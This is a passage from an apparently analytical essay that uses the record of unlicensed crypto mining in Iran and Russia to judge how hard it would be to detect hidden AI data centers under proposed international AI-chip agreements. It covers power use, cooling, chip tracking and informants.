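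An airstrike on 6 April 2026 hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology, whose president wrote that it destroyed servers and decades of research data. The center supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Miners can spread their machines across hundreds of buildings and lose little efficiency. A country with a few valuable AI servers has more reason to keep them together, where one strike can destroy a large share of them.

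A sanctioned state can also benefit from AI computing that takes place elsewhere. The Revolutionary Guards acquired a satellite from Chang Guang, a Chinese company whose researchers had trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800 accelerators, according to UA.News' *Чипи Nvidia використали для навчання ШІ супутника, придбаного Іраном*. Gulf News' *American chips, Iranian strikes* notes that nobody has established whether that model analysed the images Iran used in its attacks on American bases. But 16 accelerators would fit in an ordinary office, and these did not need to be in Iran.

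### What happened when miners turned to AI

Publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, according to Philpot, and some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from work other than mining. Several are funding the change by selling the bitcoin they had saved. These are mostly North American companies that can legally buy accelerators and borrow money to do so.

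Mining figures indicate how much capacity could have switched to AI, which contracts alone do not show because a contracted data center may not be running yet. US hashrate fell by 30 EH/s between the second and third quarters of 2026, equivalent to about 600 MW at 20 J/TH. Philpot attributes some of this fall to sites that converted to AI and some to machines that no longer earned enough to cover their electricity, but does not say how much was due to each.

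In Russia, the best-known attempt to convert a mining data center to AI failed. BitRiver said it had refitted its Buryatia site for AI, but the site had no grid connection and the company was in too much trouble to run such a project. A court opened bankruptcy proceedings against its parent company, Fox, on 27 January 2026. About 80% of BitRiver's senior managers had left by the end of 2025, and the company had closed offices and removed equipment, according to Son Dakika's *BitRiver'ın ana şirketine iflas takibi başlatıldı*.

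Russian retailers have more credible data center plans than Russian miners. The online marketplace Wildberries intends to have 20 MW of data centers by 2027, and the supermarket group X5 began building one near Moscow in April 2025 and planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026, CNews reports. If Wildberries used all 20 MW for AI, it could run about 14,000 H100s, roughly the highest estimate of how many accelerators all of Russia bought in 2025. These companies have their own uses for AI and the income to pay for it, while a mining host has to find customers.

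Government support does not solve this problem. Moscow Region's energy ministry ranks AI above mining as a use of scarce power. Podmoskovye Segodnya reports that experts consider the tax revenue from mining insignificant, so the authorities lose little by favouring other customers. But the region's mining ban freed 500 MW, enough to run about 360,000 H100s, which is at least 24 times as many accelerators as Russia seems to have bought in a year.

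### Could inspectors find hidden AI data centers?

Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the most advanced AI by controlling hardware. One of the strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would move AI chips into monitored facilities. Monitoring would start at the computing power of 16 H100s, which draw about 22 kW. The average unlicensed mine in Tehran province uses more power than that, so the search for miners is a fairly good test of how hard such small AI sites would be to find.

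#### Electricity

Scher and colleagues argue that power lines to a large AI site would be easy to see from space, as they already are for aluminium smelters. They say inspecting a site with suspicious power use "should be straightforward" for the country's authorities or an international body. They also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than intelligence.

Iran's experience makes inspection seem much less straightforward. Power company staff need a court order to enter premises, and at one industrial park people shot at them. Shared data would not help much if it were wrong, and Iranian officials disagreed about whether the mine in the Aras free zone existed.

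The capture of small miners is weak evidence that inspectors could catch small AI sites. Power companies find many miners because the miners steal electricity or use a household tariff. A 32 kW site with 23 H100s would cost about a million dollars at Google's rate, while its electricity would cost about $17,000 a year at Russian grid prices. An operator who can afford the chips has little reason to steal the power, and a customer who pays the correct bill is much less likely to attract an inspector.

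Large sites could avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large site in secret. Some cryptocurrency mines in Russia and Kazakhstan generate their own electricity from gas, which shows that off-grid computing works. But these are commercial projects that their owners had no particular need to hide, so they are not evidence that such a site can stay secret.

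#### Heat and buildings

Cooling may make a large AI site easier to identify than a mine of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10 MW AI site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small would be unusual. Many mines need only fans for cooling. So although a 5 or 10 MW mine could pass as a factory, this is weak evidence that an AI site could too.

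The difference almost disappears at 1 MW, because the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container.

Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to study the largest AI data centers. In November 2025 its public map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media. The other 85% wasn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites and was still expanding its search. But permits and company statements helped it find the sites, and a secret site in Iran would leave outsiders few such records.

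*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also suggests asking the suppliers of other specialised data center equipment where it went. Inspectors could compare a site's design with the finished building to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Neither method has a close equivalent in the search for mines, since a garage with ten machines needs no special equipment and nobody submits its design for approval.

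#### Chip records and informants

The worldwide hashrate of bitcoin mining is public, but AI models leave no public evidence of the computing power used to produce them. The closest substitute is a record of how many accelerators chipmakers have sold.

Records of who owns AI chips are already fairly good. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would need 1.4 GW of power and could fill several of the world's biggest clusters.

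Knowing who bought a chip doesn't always reveal where it went. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told American senators in December 2026 that "knowing the end users is a very complicated problem", according to Gulf News. The proposed agreements would therefore require tracking each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Without such a system, mining machines are hard to count. Their customs codes also cover other computers, old machines pass through many owners, and Iran still doesn't know its total to within a few hundred thousand.

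Baker and colleagues think that chip tracking and whistleblowers could work even if a country spread its AI development over fairly small sites. The Iranian power company's success with paid tips supports their view of whistleblowers, but most of those tips probably come from neighbours who notice fan noise or voltage drops. A government can put an AI site on a military base, where the only potential informants are people it has vetted.

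### How large a hidden site could be

The mining record gives reasons to worry about hidden AI sites. Iran has failed to find most of its unlicensed machines, even though it wants to find them and controls the grid, the police and the courts. China still hosts gigawatts of mining despite its ban. Foreign inspectors would have less access than either government and would face a state trying to stop them.

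Small sites could also become more important. If chips keep getting 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year, the power needed for a given amount of computing falls by about 90% in five years. Better training methods reduce it further. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make hidden capacity the hardest part of any agreement to enforce. Even today, they can't rule out a hidden site of tens of megawatts.

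The opposing case is that the mines known to have been hidden were small. The average seized site used tens of kilowatts. The largest known cases of unlicensed mining in Iran, the industrial park and a Chinese-owned farm in a steel plant, used perhaps 4 to 10 MW, and the authorities learned of both. Every documented mine of 60 MW or more in Iran and Russia was publicly known. This evidence is limited because a mine that stayed secret would not be documented, and the owners of the large mines mostly wanted publicity. Still, after years of mining under sanctions, nobody has produced good evidence of a secret site in either country that could run even 10,000 H100s.

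Dividing a large project among small sites would also work less well for AI than for mining. Each mining machine works alone, so 1,000 machines in 100 garages produce as much as 1,000 in one hall. Accelerators that train a large model must constantly exchange results, and ordinary internet links are far slower than the cables inside a data center. Researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, which would make small sites more practical. Running a finished model is already easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copy and answer different requests. Scattered sites are therefore a more immediate problem for an agreement that limits the use of AI models than for one that limits only the training of the largest ones.

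Chip supply is the strongest limit on a hidden site in Iran or Russia. A secret 100 MW site would need about 71,000 H100s. That is at least five times the number of accelerators Russia seems to have bought openly in 2025, and nearly 30 times the number Iran's announced AI budget could buy at Google's costs. China has obtained far more than 71,000 through smuggling, so export controls do not make such a purchase impossible. But at Google's costs, the site would take about $3.2 billion, and the buyer would have to get the chips past suppliers and investigators who are already looking for them.
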